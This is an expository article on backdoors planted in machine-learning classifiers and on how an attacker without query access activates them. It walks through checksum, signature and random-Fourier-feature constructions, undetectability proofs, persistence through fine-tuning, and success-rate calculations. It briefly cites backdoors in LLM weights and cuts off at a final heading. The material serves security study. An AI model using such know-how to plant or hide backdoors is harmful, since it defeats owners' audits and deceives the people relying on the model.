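# Test-time manipulation of backdoored models without query access

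## Backdoors, triggers and the access an attacker has at test time

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that changes the model's output on inputs altered in a way the planter knows. On other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the danger with a bank. The bank hires a contractor, "Snoogle", to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back, finds it accurate enough and starts using it. Snoogle then opens a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells customers how to change a few bits of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount requested,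 so that the bank's classifier approves the loan.

In this story, Snoogle never touches the bank's system after delivery. It sells an alteration, and the customer submits the form. Without a backdoor, an outsider would have to find a small change that switches this model's decision from refusal to approval. That would normally require either the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or the ability to submit trial applications. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 trials. Snoogle did the equivalent work before it handed the model over. How much it can still do without query access, meaning the ability to send chosen inputs to the deployed model and see its outputs, depends on what else it has.

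The alteration that activates a backdoor is its trigger. For images it may be a small patch or a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, for text a word or phrase, and in some of the cryptographic work it is a list of numbers added to the input. The backdoor key is the secret that lets its holder turn an ordinary input into a triggered one. If the trigger is a fixed patch, the key and the trigger are nearly the same thing, since anyone who knows the patch can paste it onto an image. They differ when the trigger depends on the input. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger is a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute and that is valid for only one message, so two different inputs would receive different alterations made with the same key. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues,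 2025) describes a similar image attack, in which the attacker trains a generator that produces a new trigger for each picture.

Experimenters usually report two numbers for a backdoored model. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. Abbasi and colleagues write them as

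$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\mathrm{tgt}}],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ a test input with correct label $y$, $T(x;\tau)$ the same input with the trigger $\tau$ applied, and $y_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ the attacker's target label. High clean accuracy is what gets the model past the bank's acceptance test. The success rate needs more careful reading. As the formula stands it also counts inputs that belonged to the target class already, so with ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, a trigger that did nothing at all would still score about 10%. There is also the matter of who can measure it. An experimenter runs triggered inputs through the model and counts, which is exactly what an attacker without query access cannot do with the deployed model. He has to carry a figure over from some other model, or from an earlier state of this one,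 and hope that it still holds.

### Planting and activation

Attackers plant backdoors in three main ways. An attacker who can only poison data adds altered examples, usually with false labels, to a dataset that the victim will train on, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. An attacker who controls training, as Snoogle does, can choose the data and the procedure. In some of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, this attacker can instead follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can edit weights changes a finished model directly. For example, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) modify a single layer of an image classifier in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

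All of this finishes before anyone activates the backdoor. Activation means altering an input with the trigger or key, and the attacker can do it as often as they like. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes an injection phase, which leaves the model with compromised parameters, from an activation phase, in which the attacker supplies a triggered input. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same distinction by formally defining a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, one for each phase.

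Activating a backdoor always requires some control over the input, because a backdoor that activated on ordinary inputs would lower the clean accuracy that hides it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoor attacks from other data poisoning in that the attacker also has limited access to inputs at test time. NIST calls them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

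An attacker may control only a small part of the input at test time. In an early demonstration that Goldblum and colleagues recount, a small yellow sticker on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign. Someone who places such a sticker does not control the camera, and Abbasi and colleagues report that triggers made from physical objects are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Similarly, Snoogle's customer can choose the amount he asks for, but presumably not his income, which the bank can check. If the bank rounded every amount to the nearest thousand before classification, a trigger in the last digits would disappear, and Snoogle might not find out until a customer complained.

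An attacker can compute a triggered input without seeing the model's output. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, turned one of the cryptographic constructions into working code. The attacker activates the backdoor with a single addition, $x' = x + b_k$, where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers and $b_k$ is the key. This calculation doesn't use the model's output, though the sum must still be a meaningful input, which is easier to arrange for pixel values than for a home address. NIST's list of six attacker capabilities also separates control of testing data from query access, and it names backdoor poisoning among the uses of testing data control only.

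A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do, and some threat models explicitly rule out seeing the output. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker can rewrite a language model's weight file before the victim downloads it, but afterward cannot see the victim's queries or the model's outputs or internal states.

An attacker may want to know the model's output even when he does not need it to calculate the triggered input. Snoogle's backdoor is output-setting, meaning that activation forces an approval whatever the classifier would otherwise have decided. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition for classifiers describes an output-flipping backdoor, whose activation reverses the model's prediction. With that kind of backdoor, a customer who pays Snoogle to activate it would be refused if the application was already going to be approved. Snoogle would therefore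 want to know the untriggered decision first, and might learn it from a label obtained without querying the model.

Some papers also use the terms "test-time backdoor" or "inference-time backdoor" for attacks on models in which nobody planted anything. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds a perturbation to the images that the model receives, and *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) searches for inputs that make an ordinary classifier perform a second, unintended task. These attacks are closer to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model) than to planted backdoors, because the attacker has no planted trigger to use and must work out the alteration against a finished model.

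### What an attacker can learn before he acts

The table lists five positions an attacker may be in when activating the backdoor. An observed label is an input's label that the attacker learns without querying the model, either the true answer or a decision the system has disclosed. An offline copy is the attacker's own copy of the model as delivered, which may differ from the model now in use.

| What the attacker holds | What he can learn before altering an input | Who might be in this position |
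|---|---|---|
| Key only | How to build the triggered input; nothing about how the deployed model treats that input, with or without the trigger | Someone who poisoned a public dataset and never received the resulting model |
| Key and observed labels | The true answer, or an announced decision, for particular inputs, and from it a guess at the untriggered prediction | A contractor whose customer has already had a refusal from the bank |
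| Key and an offline copy | The exact outputs of the model as delivered, with and without the trigger, on as many inputs as he likes; nothing certain about later changes | A contractor who kept the model after delivery |
| Key and queries to the deployed model | The present model's outputs on inputs of his choice, including whether the trigger still works | A contractor who can also use the finished service |
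| The current weights | Every output of the present model, computed in private, and its inner workings | An insider, or anyone at all if the owner publishes the weights |

These positions can't be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest. An attacker who observes a label may learn something about the current model, but only for one input at a time. With an offline copy, he can test any input, but the copy matches the deployed model only until the owner changes it, and he may be unable to tell whether that has happened. If the owner has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) or pruned it (removed parts of it), the backdoor may be weaker without the attacker knowing.

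The line between observed labels and queries is also less firm than the table suggests. A decision that the bank announced last year is clearly an observed label. But if Snoogle designs an application, has a customer submit it and then asks what the bank decided, it has chosen an input and learned the output. Snoogle then effectively has query access, though each query requires a loan application.

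An attacker's access at test time depends largely on how the backdoor was planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes one attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for a victim to train on it, and another who trains the model for the victim and hands it back. The attacker who publishes the dataset never sees the victim's model, but can train a surrogate model to stand in for it and rely on transfer, which means that an alteration worked out on the surrogate also succeeds on the deployed model. NIST notes that researchers have built surrogates for ordinary adversarial examples without querying the target at all. The dataset's publisher also has an advantage over someone making ordinary adversarial examples, because the poisoned data helped form the victim's model. According to Goldblum and colleagues, basic poisoning attacks aim to work on any model trained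 on the same poisoned data, and they succeed even when the attacker has no access to the training.

The contractor who trains the model can experiment on the delivered version, and some backdoors depend on this. Eggen and colleagues need two keys, one inside the network and one in the space of input images, and they find the input key by optimisation on the network itself. The trigger is that key multiplied by a weight and added to the picture. Their attacker therefore needs a copy of the model to prepare the trigger, but not to activate the backdoor. A threat model that rules out only access to the deployed model can still allow extensive earlier access to a very similar one.

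Goldwasser and colleagues note that the key can be assumed, without loss of generality, to contain an encoding of the entire backdoored model, so the activation algorithm may use the model when it decides how to alter an input. A proof that activation needs "only the key" is therefore compatible with an attacker who has a full copy of the model. Some activation steps may use the model in this way, but the addition that Collins and colleagues implement does not.

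An attacker who can query the model or has its current weights can search for adversarial examples without a backdoor, so a backdoor is more of a convenience for him. The key can still let him make smaller changes to the input. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues report that their white-box backdoors need a change of about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for naturally occurring adversarial examples. The key matters most in the first three rows of the table, where the attacker cannot search on the deployed model.

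### Two meanings of black-box and white-box

In most experimental work, the terms white-box, black-box and gray-box describe what the attacker knows. Under NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge but may be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between.

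In the cryptographic papers, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the access of the detector, the party checking whether a model has a backdoor, as Goldwasser and colleagues say in a footnote. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by querying it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with the model's full description, including its weights. Collins and colleagues describe these more plainly as two levels of auditor access. Neither term limits the attacker, who trained the model in both cases.

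The division between the two literatures has exceptions. Abbasi and colleagues use both words for the defender's access in their survey of experiments. *STEP* (2026), an experimental paper on detecting backdoors in audio models, assumes a defender who can only send inputs and read the predicted class.

Even when "black-box" describes the attacker, it doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the deployed model. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, a black-box attacker can call the deployed model through its interface. Goldblum and colleagues use the term for someone who poisons a dataset without knowing what model the victim will train on it, and who may never see an output. A claim that a backdoor works "in the black-box setting" could therefore refer to either kind of attacker, or to an auditor. If the claim is about black-box undetectability, the auditor can query the model freely,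 but the attacker who holds the backdoor key may not be able to. When the backdoor is activated, the auditor may therefore be able to see more of the deployed model's behaviour than the attacker can.

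## What the formal definitions and first proofs show

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor and proved that such backdoors can exist. The definitions don't include any reference to queries to the deployed model. Whether an attacker needs such queries depends on how each construction turns an ordinary input into a triggered one.

### Backdoor and Activate

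The definition calls its two algorithms Backdoor and Activate, and both must be efficient. Backdoor is a training procedure: it takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $\mathrm{bk}$. Activate takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a new input $x'$. For a classifier whose two possible outputs are $-1$ and $+1$, the pair must satisfy

$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x), \qquad\text{where } x'=\mathrm{Activate}(x;\mathrm{bk}),$$

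for every $x$ in some set of inputs $S$. The number $\gamma$ limits how far the triggered input may lie from the original. Depending on the construction, that distance is a count of changed coordinates or the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. The set $S$ may contain every possible input, but it doesn't have to.

A second definition covers regression, where the model returns a score anywhere between $-1$ and $+1$. Here Activate also receives a target $\hat y$, either $-1$ or $+1$, and the score on the triggered input must land close to it:

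$$|\tilde h(x')-\hat y|\le\beta.$$

If the bank's model gave each application a score, Snoogle could ask for $+1$ and get a score within $\beta$ of that, whatever the original score was.

The classification definition describes an output-flipping backdoor, and the regression definition describes an output-setting one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the output-setting kind when they summarise their contribution. The key holder picks any input and any output, and gets a nearby input that produces that output. The classification definition alone doesn't guarantee this. With only two classes, though, an attacker who knows the current prediction can still get either output. For example, an attacker who wants an application approved leaves it unchanged if the model would already approve it, and otherwise activates the backdoor.

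An attacker who can't query the deployed model may still know what it would answer, because the backdoor key may contain the whole model, according to the paper's Remark 4.3. Snoogle could then run a customer's application through that copy, see a refusal and alter the application to flip the decision, without contacting the bank.

Whether a construction needs such a copy or only a short secret depends on what its Activate algorithm calculates. If the bank later changes its classifier, the definition no longer guarantees anything.

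Undetectability is a separate requirement, and it is always relative to some honest training algorithm, which the definition calls Train. Let $h$ be a model from Train and $\tilde h$ a model from Backdoor, and let $A$ be any efficient test that returns 1 or 0. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr|\le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

$n$ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the cryptography is to break. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. The black-box and white-box versions differ only in what $A$ may see of the model.

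A backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring accuracy would tell them apart. Inputs must also have more than $n$ coordinates, or at least more than $n$ bits, and $n$ has to be large for the cryptography to be secure. Images easily meet this requirement, but a loan application with five fields may not.

### A checksum as the hidden switch

The simplest construction uses no cryptography. It divides the input coordinates of any network $N$ into $n$ blocks and gives each coordinate a sign bit, which is 1 if the coordinate is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. A block's parity is 1 if an odd number of its sign bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The attacker secretly picks one random bit per block, and the checksum passes when every block's parity equals its secret bit.

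The attacker then builds a larger network $N'$ that runs $N$ and the checksum side by side. If the checksum fails, $N'$ returns $N$'s output. If it passes, $N'$ returns the sign of one coordinate, called the output coordinate, that the attacker chose in advance.

Suppose there are nine coordinates in three blocks, the secret bits are 0, 0 and 1, and the third coordinate is the output coordinate. The attacker wants the output $+1$.

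| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.4, 1.2, −0.7 | −0.3, 0.9, −2.0 | 1.1, 0.5, −0.6 |
| Sign bits | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Secret bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Triggered input | −0.4, 1.2, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.9, −2.0 | 1.1, −0.5, −0.6 |
| New sign bits | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| New parity | 0 | 0 | 1 |

He first changes the output coordinate from −0.7 to 0.7. This gives Block 1, which had the right parity, the wrong one, so he repairs it by flipping the sign of another coordinate, 0.4. Blocks 2 and 3 already had the wrong parity, and each needs one flip. If he had repaired the blocks first and set the output coordinate last, Block 1 would have ended with the wrong parity.

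He has changed four coordinates, the most this method ever needs. It changes one for the output and at most one per block as a repair, so at most $n+1$ in all. He changes only their signs, and in each block he can flip the available coordinate nearest zero to keep the alteration small.

The attacker can carry out these steps with the blocks, the secret bits and the position of the output coordinate, without running $N$ or knowing what it would have returned. However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with this construction he can flip the output, meaning he can find an $x'$ with $N'(x')\neq N'(x)$. To be sure of a flip, he has to know the current output and choose the opposite sign. Someone with a copy of the network can look it up, as Remark 4.3 allows. A customer who only wants an approval doesn't need to know the current output.

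With $n$ blocks, the chance that randomly chosen secret bits all match a particular input's parities is $2^{-n}$. For three blocks that is 1 in 8, far too high for a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as $n=2048$, which lowers the chance of accidental activation to about 1 in $10^{616}$. The attacker may then have to change 2,049 coordinates, about 1.4% of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

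This probability is over the random choice of secret bits, and it can differ from the share of real inputs that activate the backdoor once the attacker has fixed those bits. Suppose all nine numbers in the example were quantities like age and income, which are never negative. Every applicant would then have the parities 1, 1, 1. The backdoor would activate for everybody if the secret bits were also 1, 1, 1, and for nobody otherwise. The average over all eight choices is still 1 in 8. With a large $n$, the choice that activates the backdoor for everybody almost never occurs, but all-positive inputs create a different problem, because a triggered application would contain negative ages or incomes. An attacker would have to centre the numbers first, or use some other bit of each coordinate instead of its sign.

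The checksum's secret can be discovered in two ways. Anyone who inspects the network's structure can find the extra circuit, which contains the secret bits. An outsider with enough triggered inputs doesn't need the network. Each secret bit imposes one linear equation, modulo 2, on the sign bits of every triggered input, and linear algebra can recover these equations from enough examples. An outsider who already knows the blocks needs only one triggered input and can get the secret by calculating its parities.

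### A signature in place of the checksum

Digital signatures remove the second weakness. A signature scheme has a secret signing key $\mathrm{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathrm{vk}$, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. The construction needs a strong version, in which even someone who has obtained signatures on many messages of their choice can't produce a new valid message-signature pair. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

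The construction divides an input into three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$. The part $w$ holds most of the content, $y$ is a single bit that selects the output, and $\sigma$ is a stretch of $n$ bits where a signature can go. In ordinary inputs, $y$ and $\sigma$ are just part of the data. Given an honest model $h$, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

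To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets $y=0$ to get the output $+1$ or $y=1$ to get $-1$, signs $w$ and $y$ together, and writes the signature over $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits. The output then equals the target exactly, so $\beta=0$ in the regression definition.

Signing uses $w$, the chosen bit and the signing key, but not the honest model $h$ or any output of the deployed model. This is the clearest case in the theory of an attacker who needs only the key. Snoogle could delete its copy of the classifier on delivery and still sell approvals for as long as the verification circuit stayed in place.

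Snoogle needs the input to arrive intact. If the bank's software alters one signed bit, the signature will almost certainly fail and the output will be $h$'s usual one. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes can make the construction less brittle, which matters when a defence adds noise to the input. Signatures in everyday use are hundreds of bits long, so Snoogle couldn't fit one into the last digits of a loan amount, though he could fit one into a scanned document.

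No efficient procedure that lacks the signing key can find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, because finding one would mean forging a signature. This holds even for someone who has the weights, since the verification key they can read out of the model can only be used to check signatures. Black-box undetectability follows, since every query a tester makes will get the answer that $h$ would have given.

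Someone who reads the weights may still notice that the model contains a signature checker, because the construction is not designed to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues also design a version based on lattice signatures, in which a four-layer network with threshold and sine units checks the signature. They think this version would look more like an ordinarily trained network, but they have no proof that it would escape inspection. So the bank might find the backdoor by reading the weights and still be unable to activate it even once to see what it does.

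### What a customer learns from a triggered input

Snoogle's customers receive triggered inputs, and one of them might try to work out how to make more. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help with this. The formal definition compares two outsiders who both have the backdoored model. One can also submit inputs of his choice to Activate and see the triggered versions, as many times as his running time allows. Each then tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient outsider with access to Activate, there is one without access who succeeds almost as often.

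The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone with the weights can find, and no backdoor could prevent that. If the honest training algorithm produces models without adversarial examples, the guarantee becomes absolute, meaning that every input has a triggered version and nobody without the key can find a new one.

The definition has to exclude a trivial way to cheat. An outsider who has received a triggered input $\tilde x_1$ could change an irrelevant bit of the original input and present the result, together with $\tilde x_1$, as a "new" pair. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require the second member of the pair to differ from every triggered input the outsider received. As written, the rule doesn't cover the first member, so the outsider could apparently submit an old pair in reverse order. Extending the rule to both members would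 prevent this.

The proof for signatures works by simulation. Suppose an outsider can find new adversarial examples with access to Activate. A second outsider without that access can generate a fresh pair of keys, replace the verification key in the model with his own, and run the first outsider's method on this modified model. Whenever the method needs a triggered input, he signs it himself. The method can't succeed by forging a signature, so any new adversarial example it finds must come from the underlying model $h$ and also works on the original backdoored model. The second outsider therefore succeeds without access to Activate. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates this theorem and its proof.

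This is commercially useful for Snoogle, because even a hundred customers who pooled their original and triggered applications could not produce a triggered version of another application. A customer could resubmit his own triggered application unchanged, but changing the name or amount would require a new signature. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) claims both properties, but for models whose honest training already ends with a step that scrambles the program.

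### Further training by the owner

The bank may keep training the model after delivery. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. If the gradient of the loss is zero, the weights do not change. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a network persistent for that loss, and they prove that any network can be rebuilt to be persistent for every loss while computing exactly the same function.

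The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's vote, so the majority stays the same. The final unit also tolerates small changes to its own weights. It adds the three votes, each 0 or 1, and compares the total with 1.5. Since the total is always 0 or 3, any threshold between those numbers would give the same output. No small change to any single weight affects the output on any input, so every derivative is zero. The rebuilt network is roughly three times as large as the original and one layer deeper.

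This is a complete defence against fine-tuning, but it is conspicuous, because a bank that trained its new classifier on this year's applications and saw no change at all would presumably ask why. The argument also covers only gradients that pass through the network's output. Practitioners often add a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, and its gradient could still change them. The theorem doesn't apply to pruning, which isn't gradient descent.

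Signature backdoors persist through fine-tuning less conspicuously. The bank can't make valid signatures, so its training examples contain none, and the verification circuit rejects them all. If the circuit ends in a threshold unit or a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input), the derivatives with respect to its weights are zero on these examples. The rest of the model can still learn, so the bank would see its fine-tuning work even though the backdoor remained.

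After the bank fine-tunes the model, Snoogle's old offline copy may no longer correctly predict which applications the bank will refuse. The triggered application is still approved, because activating the backdoor doesn't depend on that prediction.

### Random Fourier features

The signature construction leaves a circuit for an inspector to find. For one particular type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues give a construction that hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The network has a single hidden layer of $m$ cosine units, called random Fourier features:

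$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+\theta_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The notation $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying matching coordinates of the two vectors and adding the results. An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each offset $\theta_i$ at random between 0 and 1, then adjusts only the weights $w_i$ during training. The weighted sum is called the score, and the classifier outputs its sign.

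The malicious trainer changes how the vectors $g_i$ are drawn and nothing else. He picks a secret vector, the key, and samples each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,\mathrm{bk}\rangle$ falls very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. Adding the key to an input then has the same effect on every feature:

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+\mathrm{bk}\rangle+\theta_i)\bigr)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+\theta_i)+2\pi\langle g_i,\mathrm{bk}\rangle\bigr)\approx-\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+\theta_i)\bigr).$$

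A cosine repeats after every full turn and changes sign after half a turn. Suppose a feature is at 0.10 of a turn, where the cosine is 0.81. If the key adds 3.5 turns, the feature moves to 3.60, where the cosine is −0.81. The weighted sum changes sign because every feature does, so a score of $+0.3$ becomes about $-0.3$.

The half-turns are only approximate. If the key had added 3.52 turns in the example, the cosine would have been −0.73. When each $\langle g_i,\mathrm{bk}\rangle$ lies within $\eta$ of a half-integer and the weights have total length 1, the error in the score is at most a constant times $\sqrt m\,\eta$. The prediction is certain to flip only if the original score was further from zero than this bound. The proof therefore assumes that no valid input has a score too close to zero, and makes $\eta$ small enough to guarantee the flip. Collins and colleagues point out that the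 proof doesn't carefully justify how small $\eta$ must be, though they agree that a suitable choice always exists.

If the assumption holds for only some inputs, the guarantee covers only those, which is why the definition has a set $S$. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that Activate could handle inputs near the boundary with standard techniques for finding adversarial examples. Plain addition needs only the key, but these techniques need the model, or at least its outputs, so the version that covers every input would use the copy that Remark 4.3 permits.

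This backdoor flips the output, so Snoogle would also have to check its copy of the model, or learn the bank's decision another way, before adding the key for a customer who wants an approval. Adding the key twice roughly cancels the effect, because two half-turns make a full turn.

An inspector who knew the key could expose the backdoor in seconds by checking whether the products $\langle g_i,\mathrm{bk}\rangle$ cluster around half-integers. Without the key, he sees a cloud of points that looks round from every direction he is likely to try, although the points lie in thin parallel layers stacked along one secret direction. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Telling it apart from an ordinary normal distribution is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem (CLWE). An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors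 in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof of undetectability shows that detecting the backdoor in the trained model is at least as hard as solving the CLWE problem. If some efficient test could tell backdoored networks from honest ones, one could take a list of vectors of unknown origin, use them as the $g_i$, carry out the rest of the training normally and apply the test to the finished network. The result would reveal which kind of vectors they were, which would solve the CLWE problem. The argument works for any way of training the weights $w_i$, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. Even with proof that the trainer had run the right algorithm on the right data, a client could still receive a backdoored network unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

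The change to the input can be small. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and any whole number $c$ that the attacker chooses, the key has at most $d^{1/c}$ non-zero coordinates and length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $c=2$, the key changes at most 100 coordinates and has length 20. A larger $c$ makes the change smaller but hides the layers in fewer dimensions, and the hardness of CLWE is only established as the number of dimensions grows.

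This backdoor is easy to copy. Since $x'=x+\mathrm{bk}$, anyone who has both the original and the activated input can subtract $x$ from $x'$ to get the key. Snoogle's first customer has both, and could sell the service himself. The bank may have both too, if the customer was refused, bought the service and applied again. Collins and colleagues warn that the same offset recurring in a log of inputs could reveal the backdoor. White-box undetectability applies only to the model, so it doesn't rule out detection from the applications the bank keeps on file.

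Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor can survive further gradient descent. The derivation suggests this depends on which weights the owner trains. Adding the key negates the features regardless of the output weights $w_i$, so the flip should survive if the owner retrains only those weights, as long as scores are not too close to zero. If training changes the $g_i$, their products with the key are no longer guaranteed to be near half-integers.

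A more basic objection is that the key may give little advantage to someone who has the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the 2022 analysis does not cover whether an outsider without the key could produce adversarial examples as strong as the key holder's. For the random Fourier feature construction, they report that he can efficiently produce stronger ones. This undercuts the claim that the backdoor gives its planter special power over the model. It matters less for an attacker without query access, because the outsider in this comparison has the full model. An attacker with neither the weights nor any of the model's outputs can't find adversarial examples this way, but he can still add the backdoor vector to an input.

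*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction is also limited to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas a pretrained model's weights follow no distribution that anyone can write down. Later work tries to remove this limit.

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a second white-box construction, which they call preliminary, for networks that average a layer of random ReLU units and compare the average with a threshold. The trainer gives the random weights slightly more variance along a secret sparse direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the units respond more strongly, which raises the average above the threshold. Activation therefore pushes every input towards the positive class. If approval is the positive class, Snoogle doesn't need to know the current prediction. So a backdoor hidden from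 someone who has the weights doesn't have to work by flipping the prediction, although this version relies on a different hardness assumption and can't push inputs towards the negative class.

The table compares the three constructions that the proofs develop in full.

| Construction | Flips or sets the output | What the attacker must know to activate it | Who can detect it | Who can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
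| Checksum | Sets it, through the sign of one coordinate | The blocks, the secret bits and the output coordinate | Anyone who inspects the network's structure | Anyone who reads the secret bits from the network or collects enough triggered inputs |
| Signature | Sets it, through one signed bit | The signing key and the layout of the input | Possibly someone who reads the weights; no efficient tester limited to queries | Nobody without the signing key, if the signature scheme is secure |
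| Random Fourier features | Flips it | The key, plus the current prediction if he wants a particular result | No efficient tester, even with the weights and training data, if the lattice problems are hard | Anyone who has one input both before and after activation |

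## When an observed label can replace the model's output

Without query access, Snoogle has to know, or at least guess well, the bank's untriggered decision to get an approval from an output-flipping backdoor. Output-setting backdoors, such as the signature construction, don't require knowing that decision.

Not knowing the model's output is a problem only for an attacker who wants a particular output. An attacker who just wants wrong answers can activate a flipping backdoor on every input, without needing any labels. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a triggered input counts as an adversarial example if the model labelled the original correctly, so this attacker succeeds as often as the model is right. An attacker who wants approvals has to decide for each input whether to activate the backdoor.

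### The success rate with two classes

Suppose Snoogle can't query the bank's model but knows the correct answer for every application. It activates the backdoor when the correct answer is a refusal, and otherwise leaves the application unchanged. The table shows the results for 1,000 applications with a classifier that is 95% accurate, assuming that activation always flips the decision.

| Correct answer | Model's untriggered decision | Applications | What Snoogle does | Final decision |
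|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 780 | Leaves it alone | Approve |
| Approve | Refuse | 20 | Leaves it alone | Refuse |
| Refuse | Refuse | 170 | Activates | Approve |
| Refuse | Approve | 30 | Activates | Refuse |

Snoogle gets its approval in 780 + 170 = 950 cases, which are exactly the cases where the untriggered decision was correct. The same is true of any output-flipping backdoor on two classes. Let $t$ be the output the attacker wants, $y$ the correct label and $h(x)$ the untriggered prediction. If $y=t$, he leaves the input alone and succeeds when $h(x)=y$. If $y\neq t$, activation returns the opposite of $h(x)$, and that equals $t$ only when $h(x)=y$. So

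$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\Pr[h(x)=y],$$

which is the model's accuracy on the inputs he chooses. This result follows from the definition of an output-flipping backdoor and doesn't depend on any experiment.

Snoogle's success rate depends on the model's accuracy on Snoogle's customers, which may be quite different from the figure the bank measured. These customers are mostly people who expect a refusal. If they all come from the 200 applicants whom the bank ought to refuse, Snoogle succeeds with 170 of them, or 85%. The other 30 are refused, though they would have got their loans without Snoogle.

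The label may also help the attacker less than the headline success rate suggests. The bank approves 810 of the 1,000 applications anyway, so an attacker who did nothing would "succeed" 81% of the time. The label makes much more difference among the 200 applicants who deserve refusal, since the bank would approve only 30 of them if the attacker did nothing.

Now suppose the label itself is sometimes wrong. Snoogle acts on an observed label $\ell$, and the argument above goes through with $\ell$ in place of $y$, so it succeeds whenever the model's untriggered prediction agrees with the label. With two classes, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, the label is wrong 10% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, the success rate is

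$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=0.86.$$

Independence is a doubtful assumption, but without it the success rate still lies between 85% and 95%. If the model and the label never err on the same application, they disagree on 5% + 10% = 15% of applications, and Snoogle succeeds 85% of the time. If the label is wrong whenever the model is, they disagree on only 5%, and Snoogle succeeds 95% of the time. Shared errors therefore help the attacker. If a bank trained its model on its loan officers' old decisions, the model may repeat the officers' prejudices, and a retired officer might predict its output better than an honest forecast of who will repay.

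### Borderline inputs

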